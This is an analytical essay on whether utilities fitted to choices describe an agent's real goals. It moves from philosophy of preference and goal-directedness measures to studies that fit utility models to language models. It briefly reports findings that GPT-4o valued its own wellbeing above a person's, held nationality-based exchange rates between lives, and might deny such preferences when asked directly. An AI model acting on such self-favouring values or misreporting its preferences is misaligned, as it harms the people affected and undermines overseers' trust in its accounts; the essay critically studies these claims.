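Only the product of β and the utility u affects the predictions. The earlier fit gave coffee, tea and juice utilities of 1.39, 0.69 and 0, with β implicitly set to 1. Setting β to −1 and the utilities to −1.39, −0.69 and 0 fits exactly as well, and describes an agent who tends to choose what she likes least. The choices can't show that β is positive, so analysts have to assume that it is.

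This assumption is sensible for most people most of the time, but it treats every error as random. As Armstrong and Mindermann point out, people also make systematic errors, and someone who fails to reach a goal didn't necessarily want to fail. Some researchers therefore estimate particular biases, such as inconsistency over time, along with preferences. Their estimates can still be wrong if the agent has a bias they didn't include.

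Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because they concern what counts as roughly rational behaviour and which goals are likely. People must share many of them, since they often agree about what others want. But Americans and Indians have explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people disagree about which answers to some famous decision problems are rational.

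Suppose a woman orders lunch on 20 days. She picks soda over water on eight of the 10 days she orders at the counter, but on only one of the 10 days she orders a day ahead. If an analyst pools the orders and assumes random errors, she has picked soda nine times out of 20 and appears almost indifferent. More orders in the same proportions would only make the analyst more confident that she is almost indifferent.

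Another analyst might think she wants water and gives in to temptation at the counter. A third might think she wants soda and orders water in advance because she misjudges what she will enjoy. A fourth might treat soda now and soda tomorrow as different options and find no error. The last three accounts can fit her orders equally well.

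## What would make a fitted utility the agent's own goal

The woman who orders soda at the counter but water a day ahead may want either drink, and several accounts of her orders fit equally well. Which account describes her own goal depends partly on what having a goal means. There are three views of this, and a good fit establishes something different on each. Behaviourists hold that a preference is a pattern in an agent's choices. Mentalists hold that it is a state of mind that causes those choices. Interpretivists hold that an agent has a goal if attributing the goal to it predicts its behaviour well.

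### Preference as a summary of choice

*The Case for Mindless Economics* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2005) defends a strict form of behaviourism. *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List, 2016) interprets the essay as claiming that an economic theory should be tested only against choices, that two theories with the same implications for choice are equivalent, and that a theory should ideally represent choices as maximizing something.

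On this view, a utility function that fits every choice an agent would make leaves nothing out. If the woman would order the same lunch from any given menu whether she was tempted or had misjudged, a behaviourist sees no difference between the two explanations.

Hausman's example of Romeo, who takes poison because he thinks Juliet is dead, seems to show that economists can't infer preferences without knowing beliefs. Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, argues that economists do need some facts about the agent's mind, but only to describe the options the agent is choosing between. An economist could say that Romeo saw his options as dying or living without Juliet. His preference for dying is then still a fact about his choice.

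Critics also object that a summary of choices can't explain them, because it doesn't cite a cause. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that behaviourists should instead think of explaining as unifying. For example, a ranking of ten drinks accounts for 45 pairwise choices with one short list.

This reply applies equally to the responder that always picks the longer description. Its choices follow one simple pattern, so a behaviourist should say that it prefers longer descriptions. Saying so does no harm if the analyst only wants to forecast choices, but few people would call this preference a goal.

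### Preference as a cause of choice

Dietrich and List think behaviourists confuse the evidence for a theory with what the theory is about. Archaeologists study old pots and pans, but their theories are about how people lived. In the same way, an economist could use only choices as evidence and still believe that they reveal something else. *How mindless is standard economics really?* argues that standard economics already uses other evidence, because it has content that no procedure for eliciting choices can reveal.

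Dietrich and List argue that preferences are real by appealing to ordinary scientific practice. Physicists accept that electrons exist because their best theories require them. The best theories of economic decisions likewise require something that plays the role of preferences and beliefs. Dietrich and List conclude that economists should accept, at least provisionally, that people have such states, unless there are independent reasons to doubt the theories.

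This is a reason to believe in preferences, but not in any particular fitted function. Two utility functions, U and V, fitted the shopper's purchases of coffee and tea perfectly but ranked other baskets differently, so they can't both describe what she wants. Dietrich and List accept that choices often fit more than one explanation, and they recommend looking for new choice situations and other kinds of evidence, such as what people say about their reasons.

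They also borrow a distinction from the decision theorist Peter Wakker. A paramorphic model predicts choices correctly, while a homeomorphic model also matches the process that produces them. Suppose a drinker compares how much she would enjoy each drink in one model and consults a memorized list in another. Both models may predict all her choices, but at most one matches how she makes them. For a mentalist, a good fit to choices shows only that a model is paramorphic.

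### Goals as a way of predicting

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished two ways of predicting what a system will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and what we know about how the system is built. From the intentional stance, we treat the system as a rational agent, work out what it should believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly. Dennett held that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it will do.

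Newton's laws predict the path of a falling stone directly, so we gain nothing by giving the stone a goal. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) points out that if we said the stone wants to reach the ground, we would then have to explain why it follows a parabola and not some other path.

The philosopher Donald Davidson held that interpreters have to be charitable, by attributing beliefs and desires that make the agent largely rational. Charity rules out the interpretation that someone who always picks coffee hates coffee and always chooses badly. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone can't rule it out. An interpretivist can accept this and say that charity is part of what it means to attribute a goal.

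### The as-if objection

A representation theorem states conditions under which some utility function reproduces an agent's preferences. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does this for gambles with known odds. Savage's theorem also supplies the probabilities the agent would have to assign to events. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, object that these theorems show only how we can describe an agent. We can describe a bank machine as a tireless human teller even though it isn't one.

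In their main example, Sherlock Holmes maximizes expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy, Moriarty, but leaves his dispositions to act unchanged. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and believes a certain plan would do it, but he still acts to keep her safe. Because his choices haven't changed, the theorem still assigns him his old utilities, which no longer describe what he wants.

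In 2000, the philosopher Lyle Zynda raised a similar problem about beliefs. Suppose an agent's choices maximize expected utility with probabilities p. We can replace each p with b = 9p + 1, which runs from 1 for impossible events to 10 for certain ones. The same choices then maximize the sum of (b − 1) × utility, which is nine times the expected utility. But the b values don't obey the laws of probability. For a fair coin, heads and tails each get 5.5, which adds up to 11, while the certain event that one of them comes up gets 10. We can't tell from the choices whether the agent's own degrees of belief are like p or like b. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, likewise notes that nothing in representation theorems indicates that the probabilities they construct are the agent's own.

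One reply is that Holmes's condition is impossible, because what people are disposed to choose settles what they want. Meacham and Weisberg answer that this is an extra assumption. If it is a claim about human psychology, the evidence is against it. Many people would drive across town to save $10 on a $50 grocery bill, but not on a $2,295 computer. People who know that cockroaches are harmless may still leave the room to avoid brushing one off a desk. If the assumption is a definition of "utility", no experiment can refute it, but we have no reason to think that utility in this sense is what people want.

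Meacham and Weisberg reject the defense that the theorems describe people approximately, because rivals such as prospect theory approximate people's choices better and are no less abstract. Their argument is compatible with people having utilities of some kind, since prospect theory includes them too, but these needn't be the ones the theorems supply.

Others point out that representation theorems single out one set of beliefs and desires, apart from the scale of the utilities. Elliott (2021), in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*, denies that this settles what an agent believes and wants. He follows David Lewis, who held that very different beliefs and desires can fit everything an agent experiences and chooses, even if the agent is perfectly rational. Elliott thinks the theorems appear to contradict this only because they treat choices differently from Lewis. Lewis's solution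 was to rule out some systems of belief and desire from the start, so he too needed an assumption that choices don't supply.

Behaviourists can accept the objection, since they never claimed that utilities describe anything behind the choices. Interpretivists have a good answer to the bank machine example, because the machine resembles a teller only while it handles money. Unlike the machine, a teller would leave if the building caught fire. The Holmes example is harder for them, because his choices still fit his old goals. They could look at other behaviour, such as whether he is angry when Adler escapes. Meacham and Weisberg themselves stress that beliefs and desires are connected to anger, fear and memory as well as to choice.

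### Agent or device

Orseau and colleagues turned Dennett's two stances into hypotheses that an analyst can compare. A device follows a rule that links what it senses and did before to what it does next. An agent usually takes the best available action for some goal, but sometimes makes mistakes. If the analyst starts with even odds, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / (P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)).

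The two probabilities on the right are weighted averages, one over all the goals the analyst considers and the other over all the rules.

A thermostat is a borderline case. We can describe it as a device that switches the heating on when the room is cold, or as an agent that tries to keep the room near a set temperature. Suppose that under either description it makes errors 10 per cent of the time. Both descriptions then give "on" a probability of 0.9 in a cold room, so P(agent) stays at 50 per cent however many readings we take.

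Suppose an electrician reverses the wiring, so that "on" stops the heating and "off" starts it. An agent that knows about the change should choose "off" in a cold room. If the thermostat switches "on" in three cold rooms in a row, the probability of that result is 0.9³, or 0.729, under the device hypothesis and 0.1³, or 0.001, under the agent hypothesis. P(agent) falls to about 0.1 per cent.

Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle moving through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. They considered four goals, one for each balloon. The devices reacted only to their last move and to whatever was in front of them. The results for four paths were:

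| Path | Better hypothesis | How many times more probable it makes the path |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | About 940 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would have been enough | Agent | About 98,000 |
| In circles for 25 steps | Device | More than 200 million |
| 100 random moves | Device | About 12 |

The clumsy trip to the blue balloon is stronger evidence of a goal than the perfect trip to the magenta one. The blue balloon was hard to reach, so a simple reactive rule probably would not have got there, even slowly.

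The comparison shows only which of the two hypotheses predicts a path better. For the random path, P(agent) was 8 per cent and P(device) 92 per cent, even though picking each of the four directions with equal probability would have predicted the path better than either hypothesis.

The result also depends on which kinds of agent the analyst allows. One triangle headed for a balloon but turned back and went to the green one. When Orseau and colleagues assumed that an agent keeps one goal, the path was about a trillion times more probable under the device hypothesis. When they allowed occasional changes of goal, it was about 700 trillion times more probable under the agent hypothesis. They also classed a triangle that turned at every wall as a device, although they admit it is tempting to say that it wanted to avoid walls. Avoiding walls was not one of their four goals, so they did not test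 that explanation.

A system may also fit the agent hypothesis without planning ahead. Orseau and colleagues mention the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network can choose strong moves without searching through future positions. A mechanical description of it would be a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is short and predicts well. An interpretivist could accept winning as the network's goal, but a mentalist would want to know more about what happens inside it.

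### Scoring behaviour against chance

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. The analyst picks a utility function and predicts the system's actions with a version of the Bradley–Terry rule, in which β stands for how reliably the system follows its utilities. For one decision among n actions,

MEG = the maximum over β of the average of [ln P_β(action) − ln(1/n)].

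This measure is how much better the utility function predicts the agent's actions than random choice does. When the agent makes several decisions in a row, the analyst adds up the differences.

Suppose a mouse smells cheese to its left or right and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it −1. The best β makes the predicted chance of going towards the cheese 0.8, so the average logarithm of the predicted probability of the mouse's choices is 0.8 × ln(0.8) + 0.2 × ln(0.2) = −0.50. For random choice it is ln(1/2) = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, the highest possible score for a choice between two actions.

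A thermostat that always heats cold rooms and never heats warm ones would also score 0.69 for the goal of keeping the room comfortable. MEG compares the goal only with random choice, so it can't show that the goal explains the thermostat's behavior better than a reactive rule does.

A mouse that ran away from the cheese 80 per cent of the time would also score 0.19, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues allowed negative values because they wanted to measure how unlikely it is that the mouse's success or failure is an accident. They note that an analyst can add a minus sign for systems that do worse than chance.

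The score also depends on which variables the utility function is defined over. If the function can assign utilities to the system's own actions, any system that always acts the same way in the same situation can get the highest score, just as any policy maximizes some utility function over whole histories. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would not be very insightful. They avoid the problem by choosing variables other than the system's actions, such as where the cheese ends up.

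Even then, the highest-scoring goal may not be the one the system was built for. MacDermott and colleagues placed an agent in a grid with a cliff and rewarded it for reaching a goal area, which they varied from one to four squares along each of two edges. The agent behaved optimally for each size. The score for the true reward fell as the area grew, because more kinds of behaviour would have done well. But the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal of reaching just those squares still scored highly.

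Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that such scores measure how well a formal model fits a system, not an objective property of the system. In one of their examples, a mouse may make the same moves whether it wants this piece of cheese, any cheese or just to stop being hungry. In another, two mice compete for the same cheese. Each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do and on what the other expects of it, so calculating the best behaviour quickly becomes impractical as the number of possible decisions grows.

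An interpretivist can accept much of this, since interpretivism ties goals to an observer's predictions. But that doesn't make every attribution of a goal equally good. Going towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time over many trials is strong evidence that the agent isn't moving randomly, however we describe its goal.

### Four tests

These arguments suggest four ways to test whether a fitted utility is the agent's own goal. The three views need different tests:

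| Test | Behaviourist | Interpretivist | Mentalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| The utility function predicts choices in new settings | Needed for claims about choices not yet seen | Needed | Useful but not decisive |
| The agent pursues the same end when the means change | Not needed | Needed | Needed |
| Altering an internal state alters choices as the utility function predicts | Not needed | Not needed | Needed |
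| The goal gives a better account than rivals without goals | Not needed | Needed | Needed |

MEG covers only the situations a system actually meets. MacDermott and colleagues point out that two almost identical systems can get very different scores if their first moves lead them into different situations. They suggest that a true goal should still predict behaviour when conditions change, whereas a false one may have predicted well only because it was correlated with the true goal.

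For an interpretivist, a utility function that fails in new settings doesn't describe a goal the agent has there. A mentalist can't draw that conclusion from the failure alone, because the agent may still have the goal but hold a false belief, give in to temptation or lack the necessary skill. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a method, developed by Tom Everitt and others, that addresses lack of skill. It measures a system's abilities in controlled conditions, works out the best the system could achieve with them, and compares that with what the system does.

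A utility function can fit well because it describes only a means to the agent's goal. MacDermott and colleagues prove that MEG can't rule this out. If a mouse's movements affect its hunger only by getting it cheese, its MEG score for getting cheese is at least as high as its score for relieving hunger. To tell the two goals apart, we could offer the mouse another food or let it eat its fill before the trial. If it ignores the cheese when full, getting cheese was probably only a means.

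The thermostat with reversed wiring failed this kind of test. The test is fair only if the system can discover the change and has time to adjust, because an agent that didn't know about the wiring would make the same mistake. Interpretivists need the test because a goal and a fixed rule may predict the same actions until the old means stop working. Mentalists need it if they claim the agent wants the end and acts on beliefs about how to reach it. A behaviourist can simply add the new choices to the record.

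If a fitted utility describes an internal state that causes the agent's choices, changing that state should change the choices. Turning a thermostat's dial from 20 to 22 degrees makes it heat a room that is at 21 degrees, as we would expect if the dial stored its target. Removing the battery also changes what the thermostat does, but the battery isn't a goal, so the change in behaviour also has to match the change in utility. For example, if we lower the value an agent gives to coffee, it should choose coffee less often against every other drink, but its choices between tea and juice should stay the same.

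Researchers need to find an internal state that affects the agent's choices, not one that merely accompanies a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard discuss work by Xu and Rivera, who trained classifiers to recognize goal-directedness from the internal activity of AI models. Such a classifier may detect a state that only accompanies a goal. To test whether the state affects choices, researchers would have to alter the activity and see what the model does. Rajcic and Søgaard add that internal evidence may, like behavioural evidence, fail to settle exactly how to describe the goal.

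Interpretivists need to test a fitted utility against rival explanations that don't involve goals, because they attribute a goal only when it is useful for prediction. Mentalists need the same test because, as Dietrich and List say, we shouldn't posit states that aren't needed to explain the evidence. Behaviourists don't need it, because for them a preference for longer descriptions is as good as any other.

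The agent hypothesis easily wins the comparison if the rival device stores every choice separately. Such a device needs 45 bits to record an agent's choices from all 45 pairs of ten drinks, while a ranking of the drinks takes only about 22. If each extra bit halves a hypothesis's starting weight, as in one version of Orseau and colleagues' method, the ranking starts with an advantage of about ten million to one. But a device could also store the ranking and pick whichever drink is higher on it. That device would need about as many bits as an agent that wants the drinks in that order, and would make all the same choices.

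## Utility models fitted to language models' choices

Language models are hard to test this way because they learn from text full of people's preferences and can repeat those preferences whether or not they share them.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, show that the standard conversion is a random utility model with the logits as utilities. This conversion is the Bradley–Terry rule applied to the whole vocabulary. For example, if a model must choose between coffee, labelled A, and tea, labelled B, and "A" has a logit of 2 and "B" a logit of 1, then at the usual randomness setting the model is about 2.7 times as likely to answer "A"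 as "B".

These utilities perfectly fit the model's answer to any single question, even a factual one. When asked for the capital of France, a model gives "Paris" a much higher logit than "Rome", but this doesn't show that it prefers Paris. Only answers to different questions can conflict, by forming a cycle.

### Five hundred outcomes

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues looked for such conflicts in 23 language models, 18 open-source and five proprietary. They assembled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, including "You receive a kayak", a 10 per cent fall in global poverty, and an asteroid strike that devastates the Earth. Each question presented two outcomes as observations about the state of the world and asked which implied state the model would prefer. The model had to answer "A" or "B".

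The researchers usually asked each question ten times, and they listed the outcomes in both orders. Since 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, they asked about a sample, concentrating on pairs whose fitted utilities were close. They then fitted a Thurstonian model and tested its predictions on held-out choices.

Larger models chose more decisively and produced fewer cycles, and their fitted utilities predicted held-out choices more accurately. In the largest, the chance that three sampled outcomes formed a cycle was below 1 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for coin flips. A model that always answered "A" would produce cycles at the same rate as coin flips, because averaging over both orders of the options turns its answers into even splits. Neither random answers nor a fixed habit of picking one letter can therefore explain these results.

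However, a crude sense of good and bad could explain much of these results. Suppose a model sorts the 500 outcomes into five grades of equal size, from terrible to wonderful. It always picks the outcome with the higher grade and chooses at random when the grades are the same. Only outcomes of the same grade can then form a cycle, and just under 1 per cent of all sets of three form one. The grades alone predict about 90 per cent of the model's choices.

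The same issue affects *How AI Systems Think About Education*, which applied the method to GPT-5.1. The model's choices were free of cycles in 99.78 per cent of sampled sets of three scenarios, and the fitted utilities agreed with 92.79 per cent of its pairwise preferences. For each of 48 principles, one teaching scenario followed the principle, one was neutral and one contradicted it, making 144 in all. If a model always ranked the first type above the second and the second above the third, but chose at random within each type, 97.3 per cent of sets would be free of cycles, and scenario type would predict 84 per cent of its choices. GPT-5.1 exceeded both figures, so it probably also ranked scenarios within each type. But most of its consistency could come from recognizing what each scenario was written to illustrate.

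A rule that scores descriptions by their wording could also pass these tests. To check for this, Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini the same questions in seven languages, with typing errors, with the question rephrased and with different labels for the options. The utilities were strongly correlated, which makes it unlikely that the choices depend on particular English words or letters. The translations are weaker evidence against a preference for longer descriptions, since a long description usually stays long in another language. The correlation can also stay high when similar outcomes change order, because the full set includes outcomes as different as a kayak and an asteroid strike.

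### Predicting utility from internal activity

Mazeika and colleagues also recorded a model's internal activity as they gave it one outcome at a time, then trained a linear probe on the recordings. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activity by a weight and adds up the results. The researchers chose the weights so that the probe's outputs, used as utilities, best reproduced the model's choices. In larger models, the probe predicted held-out choices almost as accurately as utilities fitted directly to choices.

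A probe with more weights than there are outcomes can usually reproduce any set of utilities, even random ones, but overfitting can't explain how well the probe predicts held-out choices. The model's activity must therefore contain information about an outcome's place in the ranking before anyone offers the model an alternative.

The model may not use that information to choose, though. Suppose it represents how many people an outcome harms because this helps it continue news stories, but it answers questions about preferences by reproducing what people usually say. Harmful outcomes would have low fitted utilities, so a probe could predict utility from the representation of harm, even though erasing that representation would not change the model's choices. Larger models also represent most features of a text more accurately, so a probe for utility could improve with model size even if no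 model used what the probe detects.

To find out whether a model uses this activity, researchers would have to alter it and watch the choices, as with the thermostat's dial.

### Lotteries, means and open questions

A consistent ranking of outcomes doesn't determine how an agent values gambles, so Mazeika and colleagues included lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. If a model values gambles by expected utility, this lottery's utility should lie halfway between those of $100 and nothing. The average gap between the lotteries' fitted and expected utilities was smaller in more capable models. This was also true when the question stated no probabilities. For instance, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was close to the average utility of each Democratic candidate winning, weighted by their chances.

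If only the order of the fitted utilities meant anything, there would be no reason to expect a lottery's utility to lie at the right distance between the utilities of its prizes. But a model that had accurately learned how people rate descriptions could place lotteries correctly without calculating expected utility. People generally think, for example, that an even chance of $100 sounds better than nothing and worse than a certain $100.

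Another test measured whether models value some states as means to others. The researchers wrote 20 scenarios, each with two starting states that could lead to either of two final states. Suppose hard work leads to promotion 70 per cent of the time and slacking 20 per cent of the time. If promotion has a utility of 1 and no promotion 0, hard work should have a utility of 0.7 and slacking 0.2. Larger models' utilities came closer to this pattern.

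With only four utilities in each scenario, a loose fit might mean little. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making promotion less likely, and the fit became much worse, so the method doesn't fit just any utilities. They took the original result to suggest that goal-directed planning is emerging. However, people praise hard work as well as promotion, and a model that repeats both judgements would show the same pattern without planning anything.

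The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum in Boston. They compared each answer with utilities fitted to the model's choices among the possible answers. The largest models gave the answer with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time. If a question had five possible answers, random guessing would pick that answer 20 per cent of the time.

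This makes it unlikely that the utilities merely reflect how models choose between "A" and "B". *Utility Engineering* also interprets the result as evidence that models increasingly use their utilities to guide decisions. But the model was still answering a hypothetical question about what it would prefer. Someone who had memorized a critic's ranking of the paintings would give matching answers in both formats, but in a real emergency might save whichever painting was nearest the door.

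### Exchange rates between lives

The researchers calculated exchange rates between lives from the utilities of saving different numbers of people. By this method, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and roughly ten Christian lives for one atheist's. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The researchers add that the model may deny preferring one country's people if asked directly.

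Exchange rates magnify small differences in utility, so a tenfold rate can come from a mild preference. Suppose the utility of saving N people rises by 0.25 for each unit of ln(N), and every option's utility has a standard deviation of 1. A model that values saving one Japanese person as much as saving ten Americans would then save one Japanese person over one American only 66 per cent of the time.

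Critics objected that the calculation doesn't show what GPT-4o would do if its answer affected anyone. The researchers didn't ask it to advise an army, divide a charity's budget or set safety standards for factories in two countries, and it might treat all nationalities alike if they did.

Because the question presents the outcomes as observations, a model may also treat them as two pieces of news and choose the one it prefers. News that doctors have saved 1,000 people in some country implies that 1,000 people there were dangerously ill, which may be more surprising in one country than in another. The choice would then depend partly on what the model believes about disease, not only on how it values lives.

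When one critic rewrote the options to say who would die as well as who would be saved, GPT-4o's preferences between nationalities and between religions became much weaker. Many people would take the two wordings to pose the same dilemma, although a defender can argue that they describe different states of the world, so the utilities needn't match. An exchange rate that changes this much between the two wordings can't be used to predict how GPT-4o would choose between lives in general.

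### Whose preferences the answers express

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that "value systems have already emerged in AIs". They argue that a model merely repeating biases from its training data would give isolated opinions, whereas the preferences they found are consistent with one another, and more so in larger models.

However, opinions learned from people could also be consistent with one another. Nearly everyone prefers less poverty to an asteroid strike, and a model that learned such judgements more accurately would produce fewer preference cycles. A model might even treat the question as a factual one about which outcome most people would call better. The study found that more capable models have more similar utilities, and suggests overlapping training data as a cause. We would also expect this similarity if every model were learning the same human judgements. In a separate test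 of choices between money now and money later, GPT-4o discounted future money along a curve that also describes human choices.

A model may have a preference that it learned from training data, just as people have many values that they learned from parents and teachers. The important distinction is between a model that only knows what people value and one that also pursues it, but both would give the same answers to these questions.

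The researchers also told a model that it was a particular politician and fitted utilities to its answers. Its utilities as Bernie Sanders had a correlation of 0.98 with its utilities as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but only 0.13 with its utilities as Donald Trump. One model can therefore produce different sets of utilities when told to play different people. Its ordinary answers might likewise reflect a character, the helpful assistant that its developers trained it to play. But if the model plays that character in everything it does, an interpretivist may see no reason to distinguish the model from the character.

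Some of a language model's consistency may come from how it was trained. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a Bradley–Terry model, called the reward model, to the comparisons. They then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model gives each answer to a question a single number, so its ranking of those answers can't contain a cycle.

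### Budget tests

Economists have also given language models the GARP test. In 2023, *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* reported an experiment in which GPT-3.5 divided 100 points between two goods at 25 different pairs of prices. The two goods were either risky assets, payments now and in a month, payments to the model and to a stranger, or meat and tomatoes. The experimenters repeated each set of 25 choices 100 times. According to Andrews, the average efficiency index was above 0.997 for every kind of good. A representative sample of 347 Americans did the same tasks and scored lower.

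GPT-3.5's choices were about as consistent when the experimenters raised the randomness setting or told it to act as a young child or an elderly person. But its consistency fell significantly when they expressed the prices differently, giving the number of points one unit cost instead of the number of units one point bought. The budgets were identical, so an agent with a stable utility function should have been equally consistent in both versions, provided it could do the arithmetic. The lower score could reflect poor calculation or the lack of a stable preference. Consistency also fell when the model had to pick from 11 listed combinations.

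The high scores make random choice an unlikely explanation, but a simple rule could also produce them. A model that always put 50 points on each good would have an index of 1 in every version of the experiment. Andrews notes that tests with more goods and many more budgets could be more revealing, and that such data are much cheaper to collect from a language model than from people.

Later results also depend on the prompt. Andrews cites a 2025 study by Wen in which telling a model to act as an economist or a biotechnology expert substantially reduced its compliance with GARP. Rawat concludes that results vary with the prompt, the model, its version and the kind of choice. He recommends using the tests to diagnose a trained system, not as evidence that it has a stable utility function.

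In June 2026 Buchanan and Foster tested 12 models on related conditions, using choices between investment portfolios instead of budgets. Each portfolio had a stated average return and a stated level of risk. Every model ranked a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk above one that was worse in both respects. The other results varied more. In this table, 1 is a perfect score:

| Model | Rankings of three portfolios fit together | Identical portfolios get equal shares | A worse third option leaves the odds unchanged |
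|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.920 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.968 | 0.000 | 0.122 |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.301 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.857 | 0.072 | 0.498 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.503 |

The first column covers cases in which a model ranked one portfolio above a second and the second above a third. Random choices would score 0.5 in this column, so even the lowest score is well above chance. The researchers removed the effect of listing order before calculating these scores.

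The second column shows how strong that effect was. When the two portfolios were identical, most of the models almost always gave the same letter. Buchanan and Foster point out that this makes no difference to an investor, who gets the same portfolio either way. But the habit could determine which one a model chooses when two different portfolios are almost equally attractive.

For the third column, the researchers added a portfolio that was worse than the original two and checked whether the odds between those two changed. Gemma 4's score corresponds to roughly a fifteenfold change. The models' rankings were therefore much more stable than the strength of their preferences. This is a problem for calculating exchange rates, which depend on strength as well as order.

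Buchanan and Foster also fitted a formula that subtracts a penalty for risk from the average return:

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where μ is the average return in per cent, σ is its standard deviation and β measures aversion to risk. All 12 models had a positive β, from about 0.003 to 0.011. The difference matters in practice. Suppose one portfolio returns 10 per cent on average with a standard deviation of 30, and another returns 5 per cent with a standard deviation of 15. A model prefers the riskier portfolio if its β is below 5/750, or 0.0067, and the safer one if its β is higher. Qwen 3 (8B), at 0.003, would take the first, and Ministral 3, at 0.011, the second.

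These estimates could help an investor predict what a model will choose for her. They don't show that the model wants her to have a safe income. Finance textbooks recommend balancing return against risk, and a model that applied such a rule from memory could have the same β.

### Training for consistency

Developers can also train a model to have a particular utility function. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 (8B) on choices with a β of 0.0001 (nearly risk-neutral), and separately on choices with a β of 0.0045. In both cases, the model's new choices closely matched the target.

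Mazeika and colleagues trained the same model to match the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly. Its agreement with the assembly's majority on questions held out of training rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. On open questions, the share of its answers that had the highest utility fell from 36.6 to 30.0 per cent. The researchers regard this as mostly preserving the model's use of its utilities, but most of its answers to these questions did not have the highest utility before or after training. The experiment also does not show that the model uses the activity their probe detected, because the training could have changed other parts of the network.

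Andrews proposes training a model to choose consistently without specifying its utility function or having humans label correct answers. A developer would give the model a role and a series of budgets, calculate Afriat's efficiency index e for its choices, and add a penalty of 1 − e to the training objective. The developer could also describe the same budget in several ways, so that the model would be penalized for changing its answer with the wording.

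A model that reached zero penalty would be harder to exploit through a money pump, but it could have any utility function, including a terrible one. It could also learn to split every budget equally. Andrews therefore recommends combining the penalty with other training signals.

Such training would make the test less informative about goals. If a model becomes equally likely to pass with or without a stable goal, a pass is no evidence about whether it has one. A pass would still be evidence that the training had worked. To learn more about the model's goals, the developer would have to test it on choices the training was unlikely to affect.

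Aguiar and Kashaev (2026), in *GARP-EFM*, used consistency to improve predictions of people's choices. They trained Chronos-2, which is a time-series forecasting model and not a language model, on the purchases of simulated shoppers who satisfied GARP. They then used it to predict the choices of 154 real people in a portfolio experiment. Although only 20 of these people satisfied GARP over all 50 of their choices, the training reduced the error in predicting a person's next choice by 31 per cent, and the error over the next five to fifteen choices by 17 to 18 per cent.

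A forecaster trained in this way could produce consistent purchases because it has learned what consistent shoppers buy, even though it has no use for the goods. The simulated shoppers didn't maximize anything either. For each budget, a program drew random baskets until one caused no GARP violation with the earlier purchases. By Afriat's theorem, a well-behaved utility function still fits their purchases.

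## Whether fitted utilities hold up in other settings

If utilities fitted to a language model's stated choices describe something the model pursues, they should also help predict what the model does when the choice is part of a larger task, when the outcomes change slightly, or when the model has work to do.

Suppose a woman's answers at home rank coffee above tea and imply that coffee is worth twice as much to her. If she picks tea in a café, the ranking doesn't hold there. If she picks coffee but won't pay more than a few cents extra for it, the ranking holds but the magnitude doesn't. Or she may give the same answers everywhere but never cross the road to get coffee. Her utilities then predict what she says but not what she makes an effort to get, so they fail as a guide to her motivation.

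### The same choice inside different tasks

A model's survey answers may not carry over to other settings. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) examined surveys that measure how closely a model's answers match those of people from a particular culture. They tested whether the match was stable or depended on the survey's design, whether a match on a few issues predicted a match on others, and whether a prompt could reliably make a model represent a given culture. They found significant limitations in the surveys and called for systematic robustness checks.

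Pairwise choices should hold up better than ratings, because the model only has to compare two options and doesn't have to use a rating scale consistently. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had models make such choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. In a fifth, neutral version, the model saw only the question. Models could reason for up to 768 tokens before answering "A" or "B". The researchers collected more than 1.2 million choices from five models, ranging from a small version of Llama 3.1 to Claude Sonnet 4.6.

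In their first experiment, models compared 15 countries on six questions, such as which has better "vibes" and which is more democratic. For each model and question, they tested whether the choices differed between each pair of contexts. In 37 per cent of these 300 tests, the difference was significant, meaning that chance would produce one that large less than one time in twenty. For one model, Llama 3.3 (70B), they also reworded the prompts and varied the randomness setting. Rewording made a significant difference in 3 of 30 tests. Changing the randomness setting did so in 8 of 150, about as many as expected by chance.

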